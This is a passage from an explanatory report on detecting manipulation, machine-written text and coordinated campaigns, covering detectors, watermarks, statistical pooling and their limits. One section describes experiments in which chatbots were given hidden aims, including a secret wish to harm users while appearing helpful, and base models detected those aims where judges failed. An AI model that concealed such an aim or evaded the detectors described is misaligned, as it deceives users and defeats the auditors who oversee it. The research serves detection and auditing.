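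If the judge is right, the models mostly avoid the tactics that are easiest to catch. But the study's measurements of how manipulative the models are depend on the assumption that the judge can recognize manipulation. Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations, so other researchers can check a judge against those scores. The judge could read the adviser's private reasoning as well as its replies, an advantage that a platform or an ordinary user would rarely have.

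Yue and colleagues also found that the user resisted less when manipulation scores were higher (a correlation of −0.89). This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiments, in which manipulative cues were a poor predictor of how far people changed their minds. The results may differ because the user in *CogManip* was a language model, and because each point in the correlation is an average over 200 conversations, which removes most of the variation between individuals.

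Newer models may be better judges than any of these. A fair test would use long conversations, give only a small share of the advisers a hidden aim, and show the judge only what the user saw.

### Replies that change the subject

Disinformation campaigns often work by moving a conversation from its topic to a more divisive one. Linguists at Cardiff and Sheffield have developed a method for identifying this change that relies less on the words themselves (Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts, 2026, *Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation*).

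One system prompts an LLM to write several replies that a reasonable person might give to a comment, then compares them with the real reply. If the real reply is very different, it may be an attempt to derail the conversation.

In an example from News Arena's *Beat AI disinformation easily now* (2026), one person jokes that Volodymyr Zelensky must wonder how many foreign secretaries Britain gets through. Another replies by calling Zelensky a "little tyrant" who bans his opposition. The LLM's suggested replies, such as "One too many?", stay with the joke about British politics. The system can detect that the actual reply differs from the suggested ones without deciding whether the accusation is true.

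The team's work built on its earlier paper, *Developing a discourse space for analysing online discourse* (2025), which examined 1,684 pairs of comments on 50 YouTube videos. The team marked each reply for 25 features and rated how far it derailed the conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. According to News Arena, 65% of the derailing replies did not follow logically from the comment before them, 36% contained a red herring and 20% contained a personal attack.

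The automatic system identified derailing comments correctly about 77% of the time, roughly twice as well as systems that measure the emotional tone of individual words. Its results were close to the level of agreement between human annotators. This is encouraging because red herrings are among the techniques that annotators find hardest to recognise, and a classifier that sees a sentence without its context is unlikely to find them.

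However, the researchers found that their system relied on different cues from the human annotators, which introduced some bias. They propose using it as an early warning for moderators, since people go off topic for many innocent reasons. Under a video full of praise for the steel kettle, the most unexpected reply might come from the employee who warns that some of them overheat, while a paid reply that agreed with everyone else would not stand out.

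## Detecting that a text was written by a machine

Detectors of machine-written text look only for traces of how a message was produced, not at its claims or tactics. Most readers do little better than chance at recognizing machine-written text, but software has become much better at it since 2024. The four main methods are classifiers trained on examples, tests of how predictable a text is, tests of how a model rewrites it, and watermarks added while the model writes.

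All four work with tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. A hundred tokens are roughly 75 English words, and Ruth's four-sentence kettle review would be about 50 tokens long.

### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, a developer collects human texts, ideally written before ChatGPT's release, and has language models write texts of the same kinds. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to move its scores for human texts towards 0 and its scores for machine texts towards 1. The developer then scores human texts that the classifier hasn't seen and picks a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of these texts exceed. Some developers also search for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retrain it on them.

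Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. The detectors missed at most 1% of the passages that leading models wrote from a simple request. In a harder condition, they missed between 10% and 18%, and more in scientific writing.

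An LLM judge can now detect machine-written text without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1, a specialized detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. This ability is recent, since on a smaller sample GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's developer, but the general-purpose models did as well as its product.

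These error rates are far better than those of the judges that looked for manipulation. If 1% of texts were machine-written, a detection rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% would give a precision of 99%. GPT-4.1's precision at finding manipulation was about 4% at the same prevalence. The false-positive rate is imprecise because it is based on one error in 9,687 texts, but even if the true rate were 0.06%, precision would be about 94%.

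The documents averaged 751 words, however, and most were familiar kinds of text, such as essays, news and fiction. Classifiers can do much worse on other material. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught only 32% of machine-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDF files. Resetting the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1% raised this to 66%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the same detector flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period with little or no machine text, but caught only 71% of machine-written texts in languages other than English.

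Results on real websites are harder to interpret because nobody knows for certain which texts a machine wrote. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 105 articles from sites that earlier reporting had linked to mass-produced AI content. If a machine wrote all of them, each detector missed about 30%. Accuracy also varies widely between detectors. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, found almost no errors by Pangram, while open-source alternatives flagged up to 78% of human texts as machine-written.

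### Likelihood tests

A likelihood test scores a text by how predictable it is to a language model. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. After "boils a litre in under three", for example, it might give "minutes" a probability of 90% and "songs" a probability close to zero. Models mostly pick high-probability tokens, so machine text tends to be more predictable to another model than human text is. The test needs no labelled examples to produce a score, but it does need some human texts to set the threshold for classifying a text as machine-written.

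The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The simplest test flags texts whose perplexity falls below a threshold. Related tests use each token's rank among the model's predictions, or the entropy of those predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across possible next tokens.

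Human writing can have low perplexity too. A standard legal clause is predictable, and so is simple, correct English written by someone who learned the language at school. Several detectors are known to flag non-native writers more often than native ones.

Later detection methods compare a text with alternative versions of it. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes several. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes many slightly altered copies of a text and uses a model to calculate how probable the original and each copy are. A machine-written text tends to be more probable than its altered copies, because the model that wrote it picked likely wording. Changes to a human text are about as likely to raise its probability as to lower it. The score is the original's average log-probability minus the copies' average, divided by the spread among the copies. Fast-DetectGPT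 saves time by sampling alternative tokens at each position, and DNA-GPT cuts off the end of a text and has a model write a new ending for comparison.

Binoculars, from 2024, compares two models. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to review a kettle in the voice of a pirate. The result will have a high perplexity because few people write like that, so a simple test may take it for human writing. Binoculars corrects for this with a ratio:

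score = surprise at the actual tokens / surprise expected from a machine

Binoculars computes a ratio of two surprise scores. Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability a model gives a token, averaged over the text. The numerator is the surprise of the actual tokens under one model. For the denominator, a second, closely related model predicts what might come next at each position, and Binoculars calculates the average surprise of those predictions under the first model. An odd subject or style, such as a pirate voice, raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out. A low ratio means the text is no more surprising than a machine's continuation would be, which suggests that a machine wrote it.

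A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at strict thresholds. *WaveDetect* (2026) presents a newer detector with an AUC of 0.98 on RAID, a large public benchmark. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught only 55% of machine texts, and Binoculars caught nearly 19 percentage points fewer. In *MGTEVAL* (2026), which compared 26 detectors, TOCSIN had an AUC of 0.95 but caught no machine texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because a few human texts scored higher than every machine text.

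### Rewriting tests

A chatbot asked to improve a text usually changes very little if a chatbot wrote it, and tends to change more if a human did. In 2024, Mao and colleagues used this difference to build a detector called RAIDAR, which *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024) describes and tests on Hindi.

RAIDAR uses a language model to rewrite the text, usually several times with different instructions. It then counts the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the original into each rewrite, called the edit distance, and divides it by the length of the text so that long and short texts can be compared. A classifier trained on these distances then classifies the text, with smaller distances suggesting that a machine wrote it.

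RAIDAR detects machine-written text by asking a language model to rewrite it and measuring how much changes, since models tend to change human writing more than machine writing. Suppose a shopper writes, "Had it 2 months, boils dead quick, no complaints." A model might turn this into "I've had it for two months. It boils very quickly, and I have no complaints," which changes more than half of the text. If a chatbot had written the second version, a model asked to improve it might change only a word or two. RAIDAR needs only the rewritten words, so it works with models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities. But it may mistake a professional copywriter's work for a machine's because there is little to improve, and each check requires several rewrites, which is expensive for a platform with millions of posts.

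*Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a small model writes a title for a text, then measures how much easier the text is to predict with the title than without it. The idea is that machine text often expands a short instruction, so a title should affect its predictability differently from that of human text. On revised machine texts, the AUCs of six existing detectors averaged between 0.65 and 0.70, while the new method's was 0.96. The texts came from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

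### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the model's operator adds on purpose, unlike the accidental traces that the first three methods look for. In a well-known design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the model's vocabulary into marked and unmarked tokens, then makes the marked ones slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so readers don't notice a preference for particular words. Someone with the key can later reconstruct the divisions and count the marked tokens.

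The test asks whether that count is higher than chance would explain:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

- T is the number of tokens tested.
- G is the number of those that are marked.
- γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that is marked at each step, and therefore the share of marked tokens to expect in a text without a watermark.

The numerator is how many more marked tokens the text has than chance would produce on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in text without a watermark. Suppose half the vocabulary is marked at each step (γ = 0.5) and the watermark raises the share of marked tokens to 64%.

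| Tokens | Marked tokens expected by chance | Marked tokens found | z | Chance of at least that many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 16 | 1.4 | 11% |
| 100 | 50 | 64 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 400 | 200 | 256 | 5.6 | About 1 in 80 million |

The watermark is equally strong in all three rows, but z grows with the square root of the length, so a text 16 times as long scores four times as high. A platform that flagged every 25-token post with 16 or more marked tokens would wrongly flag about 115,000 of every million unwatermarked posts. No 25-token post could reach a z of 5.6, because z would be only 5 even if every token were marked.

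A watermark's false-positive rate follows from the formula, so setting a threshold doesn't require a collection of human texts. This is an advantage over the other methods, but the formula assumes that tokens behave independently and is less exact for short texts. A watermark is also weaker where only one word will fit, because the program has no marked alternative to favour.

The larger problem is that watermarks don't cover all machine-written text. Lawmakers have begun to require AI companies to mark generated content, but a manipulator can use an open-weight model that adds no watermark. Ordinary editing can also greatly weaken a watermark, as Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*. A low z is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote a text, even though a high z is good evidence that a particular model did.

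### Why short posts are hard

Likelihood tests are also less reliable on short texts, because each token adds only a little evidence. Janga and Zhan (2026) measured this in *How Short Is Too Short?*, using encyclopedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, with machine texts from two small open-weight models. The table shows the detection rates when a separate threshold is set for each length, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%.

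| Tokens | Log-likelihood (perplexity) | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 3% | 11% |
| 50 | 10% | 9% | 22% |
| 100 | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| 200 | 36% | 37% | 59% |

At 50 tokens, the length of Ruth's review, even Binoculars would miss nearly four out of five machine texts. At 10 tokens, the two simpler tests were slightly less likely to flag a machine text than a human one. Wu and colleagues found that short texts are hard to classify partly because scores fluctuate most over the first few tokens.

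Using one threshold for every length produces more false positives on short texts. When Janga and Zhan set a Binoculars threshold on 200-token texts and applied it to 10-token texts, the false-positive rate rose to 29%. The scores of human-written texts vary more when the texts are short, just as the share of heads varies more in ten coin tosses than in two hundred, so more of them cross the threshold by chance.

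Janga and Zhan propose that detectors set thresholds by text length and return "not enough text" when they can't catch a useful share of machine-written texts. If the required share were 80%, all three tests would return that result at every length in the table. In the paper's formula, the necessary length grows with the inverse square of the gap between average human and machine scores per token, so a text must be four times as long if the gap halves. The log-likelihood test would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. Better classifiers need less text, but the experiment didn't include them.

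### A limit on what any detector can learn from one text

A better detector can't always solve the problem. If people and machines sometimes write the same text, nobody can tell from that text alone which of them wrote it. Sadasivan and colleagues expressed this limit as a formula in 2023:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV stands for total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, it is the largest difference that any rule for flagging texts can achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. TV is 0 if machines produce each text as often as people do, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

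The bound follows from this definition. A detector's detection rate can't exceed 100% or its false-positive rate plus TV, whichever is lower. The AUC is the area under a graph of the detection rate against the false-positive rate. The best possible graph starts at TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%, and stays there. The area under it is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
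|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The formula doesn't give the value of TV for real texts. The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that TV is very high for long, fully machine-written documents, since a detector can catch 97% of them with almost no false positives only if TV is at least about 0.97. For a short post like "Great kettle, boils fast", TV is probably close to zero.

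The limit applies to one text at a time. Suppose that 55% of a chatbot's short posts and 45% of people's contain a comma, and that the posts are otherwise identical. TV is 0.1, and guessing from a single post would be wrong 45% of the time. But among 1,000 independent posts from one source, an average of 550 would have commas if the source were a chatbot and 450 if it were a person. Calling the source a machine if more than 500 posts have commas would be wrong less than once in a thousand. TV can also be measured between collections of posts, and it approaches 1 as the collections grow unless the distributions are exactly the same. Chakraborty and colleagues used this argument in 2024 to show that detection remains possible with enough samples, though the number required rises as machines write more like people.

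### Messages on social media

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) shows how much detection can differ between one message and many. The researchers collected 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from Reddit and Telegram, had language models write counterparts in the style of the same users, and trained several classifiers on the pairs.

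For a more realistic test, the researchers used Fox8-23, a collection of posts from real Twitter accounts that ran on language models and had inadvertently revealed it. None of the classifiers had been trained on it. Each account's score was the average of its messages' scores. The table gives AUCs.

| Detector | Own data, one message | Own data, whole account | Twitter, one message | Twitter, whole account |
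|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, adapted for many languages | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Classifier using hand-picked features of language | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Classifier based on the language model XLM-RoBERTa | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The best classifiers were nearly perfect on messages like those they had trained on, but much less accurate on single Twitter posts. An older classifier dropped further, from an AUC of 0.999 on data like its training data to 0.62 on Twitter. A moderator therefore has reason to doubt any accuracy figure that comes only from a developer's own test set.

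Averaging over an account's messages recovered most of the loss. One classifier reached an AUC of about 0.97 on Twitter with 20 messages per account, and 0.99 with all of them. On the researchers' own data, the XLM-RoBERTa classifier's AUC also rose with message length, from 0.92 for messages of up to 50 characters to 0.99 for those over 150.

The Twitter result probably overstates how well detection works on today's accounts. Fox8-23 dates from 2023 and contains only accounts careless enough to reveal themselves. Trokhymovych and colleagues also found that messages from the larger of their two models were harder to detect, and they warn that more advanced bots could be significantly harder for their classifiers to detect. They advise against using the classifiers to ban accounts automatically.

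### Texts that people and machines write together

This section has so far treated every text as the work of either a human or a machine, but the review that the pensioner had a chatbot write from his notes is the work of both. Geng and Poibeau argue that researchers have never agreed on what "LLM-generated text" means, and that detectors' scores are easy to misread as a result. If a chatbot corrects three commas in a letter, one benchmark may label the letter human-written and another machine-written.

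Even light editing by a language model can trigger a flag. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of academic paper abstracts that a language model had refined, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The researchers presumed that people had written the originals, but some may already have contained machine text. The flags are correct in the sense that a model did touch the text, but a reader would be wrong to take them to mean that a machine wrote the paper.

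Human editing can also change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Some detectors scored the edited versions higher and others scored them lower, and false-positive rates on the same human texts varied widely. Detectors that relied on token statistics were often more likely to flag edited texts, apparently because they treated polish as a sign of machine writing.

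AI editing and AI writing leave different traces. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human and machine texts and 273,420 human texts that a model had edited. Fully machine-written texts had a more varied vocabulary and more even word use than human texts. A simple classifier using only such features could usually tell the two apart with over 90% accuracy. Edited texts were only slightly more varied than their originals, and their word use was less even. The classifier could tell edited texts from machine-written ones but was much worse at telling edited texts from human ones.

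Likelihood tests also perform poorly on texts that people and models produced together. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test set, the log-likelihood test was correct about 52% to 55% of the time on such texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is close to guessing.

Some detectors add a "mixed" label, but it is less reliable than the others. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among the essays that GPTZero labelled as AI. The false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted mixed labels and less confident verdicts. In a small set of trials in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), sentences changed category when only the text around them changed.

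In theory, enough human text can hide a machine's contribution completely. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) calculates how much is enough in a simplified model of writing. If the machine is never more than 1.25 times as likely as some human writer to choose any given token, replacing 20% of its tokens could make its output match that writer's exactly. The total variation distance (TV) between them would then be zero, and even an unlimited number of texts wouldn't help a detector. Nobody knows the real ratio. The paper also proposes limiting how strongly any one token can count as evidence of a human author. When human passages replaced a random 20% of each machine text, this limit raised Binoculars' detection rate by 27 percentage points at a target false-positive rate of 5%.

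It may be more useful to ask what the machine contributed to a text. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates which words a model edited, and *IdeaLens* (2026) estimates whether the ideas came from a person or a machine, regardless of who worded them. IdeaLens scores texts from 0 to 100, where 100 means the ideas came from a machine. Human peer reviews that a model had polished averaged 4, while reviews that a model had written from only the paper under review averaged 77. Reviews that a model had written from a person's notes averaged 69. The pensioner's kettle review might get a similar score, although he supplied the facts and the opinion himself.

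### Why origin is weak evidence of manipulation

Suppose a detector could always tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and a shopping website ran it on the 1,000 kettle reviews from the first section. Of the 100 manipulative reviewers, 60 used a chatbot. So did 360 of the 900 honest ones, because they were in a hurry or unsure of their spelling. The detector would flag 420 reviews, of which 60 are manipulative, so its precision at finding manipulation would be 14%, compared with 10% for picking reviews at random. It would also miss the 40 manipulative reviews that people wrote themselves.

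These numbers are invented, but the strength of a flag as evidence of manipulation depends on how much more often manipulators use AI than honest people do. As honest use grows, a flag becomes weaker evidence, however accurate the detector is. If honest reviewers used chatbots more often than manipulative ones, a flag would even count slightly in the writer's favour. Honest use is already common. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found machine-written text in the work of many news organisations, most of which presumably weren't trying to manipulate anyone. Failing to disclose a chatbot's role may breach readers' trust, but it doesn't make an accurate weather report manipulative.

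People also write propaganda, as they did for centuries before language models existed. If a detector correctly labelled the articles that the "International Burke Institute" copied as human-written, a careless reader might take this as a sign that the institute was genuine.

A text's origin matters more when it contradicts what the sender has said. If fifty accounts claim to belong to kettle owners writing in their own words, and a watermark shows that one model wrote all their posts, then at least the claim about using their own words is false. The watermark still doesn't show that the accounts are working together, since fifty strangers could have used the same popular chatbot.

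## Combining weak evidence from many messages

Suppose an account on a shopping website has posted 300 reviews of kitchen appliances, and 90 of them mention noise. Suppose also that a kettle manufacturer's copywriters mention noise in 30% of their reviews, and ordinary customers in 20%. A moderator trying to work out whether one of the copywriters wrote the reviews can learn almost nothing from one review but a good deal from all 300.

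### How the scores add up

The log-likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a message is if it came from source A than if it came from source B:

log-likelihood ratio = log P(message | A) − log P(message | B)

Here P(message | A) is the probability that A would write that message. If the moderator checks only whether a review mentions noise, a review that does scores log(0.30/0.20), or +0.41, and one that doesn't scores log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. A positive score is evidence that the copywriters wrote the review.

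Messages are independent if, for a given source, one message's score doesn't help to predict another's. The probabilities of independent messages multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the moderator can add the scores. A single mention of noise favours the copywriters by 1.5 to 1. The account's total of about 8.5 favours them by more than 4,000 to 1. She still has to allow for how rare such accounts are. If the copywriters run one account in a thousand, the odds that they run this one are between 4 and 5 to 1.

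As messages accumulate, the gap between the average totals of the two sources grows in proportion to their number. The random scatter in each total grows only with the square root of that number, because high and low scores partly cancel out. The separation, which is the gap divided by the scatter, therefore also grows with the square root, as a watermark's score does with the length of a text. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then for k messages:

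AUC = Φ(√k × s / √2)

Here, s is the separation for one message, in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

A simulation in *Tyche* (2022), which presents a programming library for reasoning with probabilities, shows how quickly weak evidence from many messages adds up in ideal conditions. The program had to identify which of three people had written a set of messages. With one message, it was right 77%, 72% and 50% of the time, depending on the person. With ten, it was right 98%, 97% and 94% of the time. The simulation drew every message independently, and the program was given the exact probability that each person would write it. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real manipulator, so an investigator has to estimate them.

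### Scoring answers under a suspected aim

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) uses probabilities from a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, before the further training that turns it into a chatbot. A base model has learned to predict the writing of many kinds of people, so it may also be able to predict how an assistant with a particular secret would write.

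The method gives the base model a short description of an assistant, then a user's question, then the answer under investigation. The base model calculates the log-probability of the answer given the text before it. The method repeats this calculation with a different description, and the answer's score is the difference between the two log-probabilities. The method requires the two descriptions but no labelled examples.

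In the first test, Amram told a chatbot that it loved either owls or trains and should put that love into its answers, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. The lists contained no visible trace of owls or trains. But Cloud and others had already shown that a second model trained on such lists could pick up the first one's love of owls, so the lists must contain some hidden trace of it. The chatbot was the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open-weight model, small by current standards, and its own base model did the scoring.

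With one list, the AUC for telling the owl-lover from the train-lover was 0.62, not much better than guessing. With 30 lists, it was 0.96. The formula predicts nearly the same value. An AUC of 0.62 corresponds to a separation of about 0.43 standard deviations, and multiplying that by the square root of 30 gives about 2.4, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.95.

The second test is closer to manipulation. Amram told the chatbot that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so here, and should therefore be helpful, harmless and honest. The chatbot then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram used word filters and an LLM judge to remove any answer that looked harmful or odd, and compared the rest with answers from the same chatbot without the secret instruction.

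| Answers pooled | AUC predicted from the first row | Owls or trains (numbers) | Secret wish to harm or no instruction (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

As a judge, GPT-4.1 received both possible instructions and had to identify which one had produced each answer. Its pooled AUC over 30 answers was 0.48 for the secret wish to harm, no better than guessing. Olmo's chatbot scored 0.36 in the same role. Amram added up the judges' scores in the same way as the base model's, but adding scores helps only if each one slightly favors the correct answer.

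Amram also compared the secret wish to harm with a secret wish to become the user's closest friend. When asked about a lazy member of a group project, both versions of the chatbot recommended a polite talk about sharing the work fairly, so a judge would struggle to tell them apart. The base model scored the answer from the version with the wish to harm at +0.7, towards harm, and the other answer at −1.4, towards friendship. Over 30 answers, its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4.1.

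The answers contain much more information than the base model can extract. When the chatbot that wrote them calculated their probabilities under the exact secret instruction, it reached an AUC of 0.97 from a single answer. An outside investigator would not have that instruction and often would not have the model either. But a base model from a different family, Qwen, reached an AUC of 0.82 from 30 of Olmo's answers.

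The chatbot did nothing harmful, so the method was detecting the trace of an instruction. When Amram gave the chatbot easy opportunities to do harm, it took them no more often than the ordinary version did. The method might be useful to an auditor because it could reveal a hidden aim before anyone acts on it.

### Choosing the hypotheses

An auditor has to guess the hidden aim before testing for it. Amram tried a broader search with six possible instructions, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The base model picked the correct instruction 50% of the time from ten answers and 56% from thirty. The small gain from the extra twenty answers suggests some of the error was systematic, and correcting for the base model's general preference for certain descriptions did raise the figure to 62%.

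A vague hypothesis is a poor substitute for a specific one. A description that mentioned only "a hidden intention" separated the secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones as well as the specific description did, but it also perfectly separated the owl-lover's answers from ordinary ones, although the owl-lover had no secret. The vague test was mostly detecting that the chatbot had received some special instruction, so it might also flag a shop's assistant that had been told to be cheerful and mention the opening hours.

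Across 30 text answers, the base model could tell an owl-lover from an eagle-lover with an AUC of 0.82. In a control where Amram also told the chatbots not to mention their favourite bird, the AUC fell to 0.56, with a margin of error that includes 0.5, the AUC for guessing. The base model may have relied on words or a style associated with each bird. With number lists, which can't contain such words, the AUC was still 0.70, and the base model could still tell owl-lovers from train-lovers in text.

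All these experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from two families, and the hidden aims came from instructions. Training can also give a model a hidden aim, and Amram cites research in which outside audits mostly failed to find a secret loyalty created this way. Each set of answers came from a single source that Amram already knew. Amram did not test the method on a real influence operation, which may use several models and human editors, and whose messages arrive mixed with everyone else's.

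Mixing the manufacturer's reviews with other people's can by itself make detection much less accurate. Suppose a website pools 30 reviews of the steel kettle, and the manufacturer wrote only 10 of them. With the signal from the number lists, the AUC would fall from 0.95 to about 0.71, because the other 20 reviews add noise but no evidence. Pooling by account wouldn't help if the manufacturer pays 30 people like Ruth to post one review each.

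### Small artificial campaigns on social media

Messages from a campaign may still cluster in ways that a platform can observe. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) looks for "artificial micro-campaigns" by scoring each message for signs of machine writing, then combining the scores by user, time window and topic. If many accounts each post once, grouping by user would not reveal the campaign, but grouping by time and topic might show a burst of suspicious messages about one subject in one afternoon.

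Testing such a system requires a campaign whose messages are all known, and real examples are scarce. Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues attribute this scarcity to platforms' strict data-sharing rules in *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, and propose building artificial campaigns from pieces of original ones. Grimme used GPT to write the campaign messages and planted them in streams of real posts. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa did best among the detectors tested on single messages. When Grimme combined the scores, the planted campaigns showed up as clear patterns.

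A campaign is easier to detect when its posts appear close together, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a detector flags 60% of machine-written posts and 10% of human ones, and a campaign plants 40 posts among 200 human posts about kettles in one hour. If all 240 posts were human, the detector would flag about 24, with a standard deviation of about 5. With the campaign's posts included, it flags about 44, which is more than four standard deviations above normal. If the same 40 posts were spread over a week with 10,000 posts in total, they would add about 20 flags to the usual 1,000, which is less than the standard deviation of 30.

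This fits an earlier experiment by members of the same group. In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) found that unreliable classifiers could still uncover a campaign, provided it released a large amount of artificial content at once. A campaign that posts a little every day would be harder to find.

Grimme then applied the system to posts from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with signs of coordination across users, time windows and emerging topics. The increase is plausible, since Macko, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Speculation*, also found that machine-written text became more common in real disinformation datasets after the release of ChatGPT. But honest use of chatbots was growing too, so more AI-generated content is weak evidence of more campaigns. The signs of coordination are more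 interesting but harder to check. Nobody planted these campaigns, so there is no list of the accounts that took part.

Machine writing leaves traces that can be combined across messages. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compares social media replies by nine models with human replies, using software that counts words related to particular subjects and emotions. On Reddit, eight of the models differed from people on all or nearly all of the ten categories where differences were most common. Choosing those ten makes the result look stronger than it would across all categories. The differences also varied by model and platform, so a detector trained on Reddit replies might do worse on X.

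Once investigators know which texts belong to a campaign, they can pool them to learn how its operators worked. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) does this for a real AI-driven campaign, using prompts that leaked into the texts, repeated wording, and a rewriting test to help identify the model.

### How shared errors can produce a false campaign

Everything so far depends on the detector's errors cancelling out. Suppose a news site reports that some of the steel kettles overheat, and within an hour 40 owners post honest warnings that borrow the formal language of the safety notice. The detector wrongly flags 5% of all honest posts but 30% of those written in that style, so it flags 12 of the 40. The website might wrongly conclude that it had found a campaign, because the chance of 12 or more false flags would be less than one in two million if the errors were independent. But these errors share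 a cause, which is the detector's tendency to misclassify formal language.

Even a small correlation matters. If every pair of scores from the same source has a correlation of r, then k messages provide only as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 30 messages are worth about eight, and the AUC for the number lists would be 0.80 instead of 0.95. No quantity of messages could be worth more than ten. Amram's results match the prediction for independent scores so well partly because the chatbot answered each question separately. People on social media reply to one another and quote the same news.

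Pooling can also make a wrong answer look certain. In one of Amram's tests, the judges had to tell the owl-lover's number lists from those of a chatbot with no special instruction. Their scores slightly but consistently favoured the wrong source, and over 30 lists their AUCs fell to 0.02 for Olmo and 0.21 for GPT-4.1. The base model's totals were also misleading, even where it ranked the sources correctly. For the secret wish to harm, a total of +10 over 30 answers should mean odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of that wish, but under the correction Amram fitted to the known answers, it slightly favours the chatbot with no secret.

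Amram found a way to reduce this problem when the auditor can use the suspect model. The auditor gives the model each suspected instruction in turn, collects its answers and checks how they score. Corrections from another model or another pair of hypotheses didn't work reliably. It is also useful to score the answers under unrelated descriptions, because if a description about trains separates two sources as well as one about owls does, the separation has little to do with owls.

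A platform usually can't get sample messages from a manipulator, but it can test its detector on innocent groups. For example, before accusing kettle owners of coordinating their posts about a recall, a website could check how its detector scored posts about an earlier toaster recall. This check matters most for emerging topics, because a detector may make the same error on every honest post about an unfamiliar topic. The website also has to allow for the number of groups it examines. If it tests 10,000 combinations of user, hour and topic at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, it should expect to flag about ten innocent groups, even if all the errors are independent.

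More posts about the overheating kettles won't correct the detector's mistake about official language. A different kind of evidence might correct it, such as login records that show whether 40 people or one person posted the warnings.

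## Finding a campaign through its accounts, timing and repeated text

When 40 warnings about a kettle appear within an hour, the accounts' behaviour may show whether 40 people posted them independently. "Coordinated inauthentic behaviour" is the usual term for accounts that pose as independent while acting together under hidden direction. Detection methods mostly identify the coordination, using similarities that independent people would be unlikely to produce.

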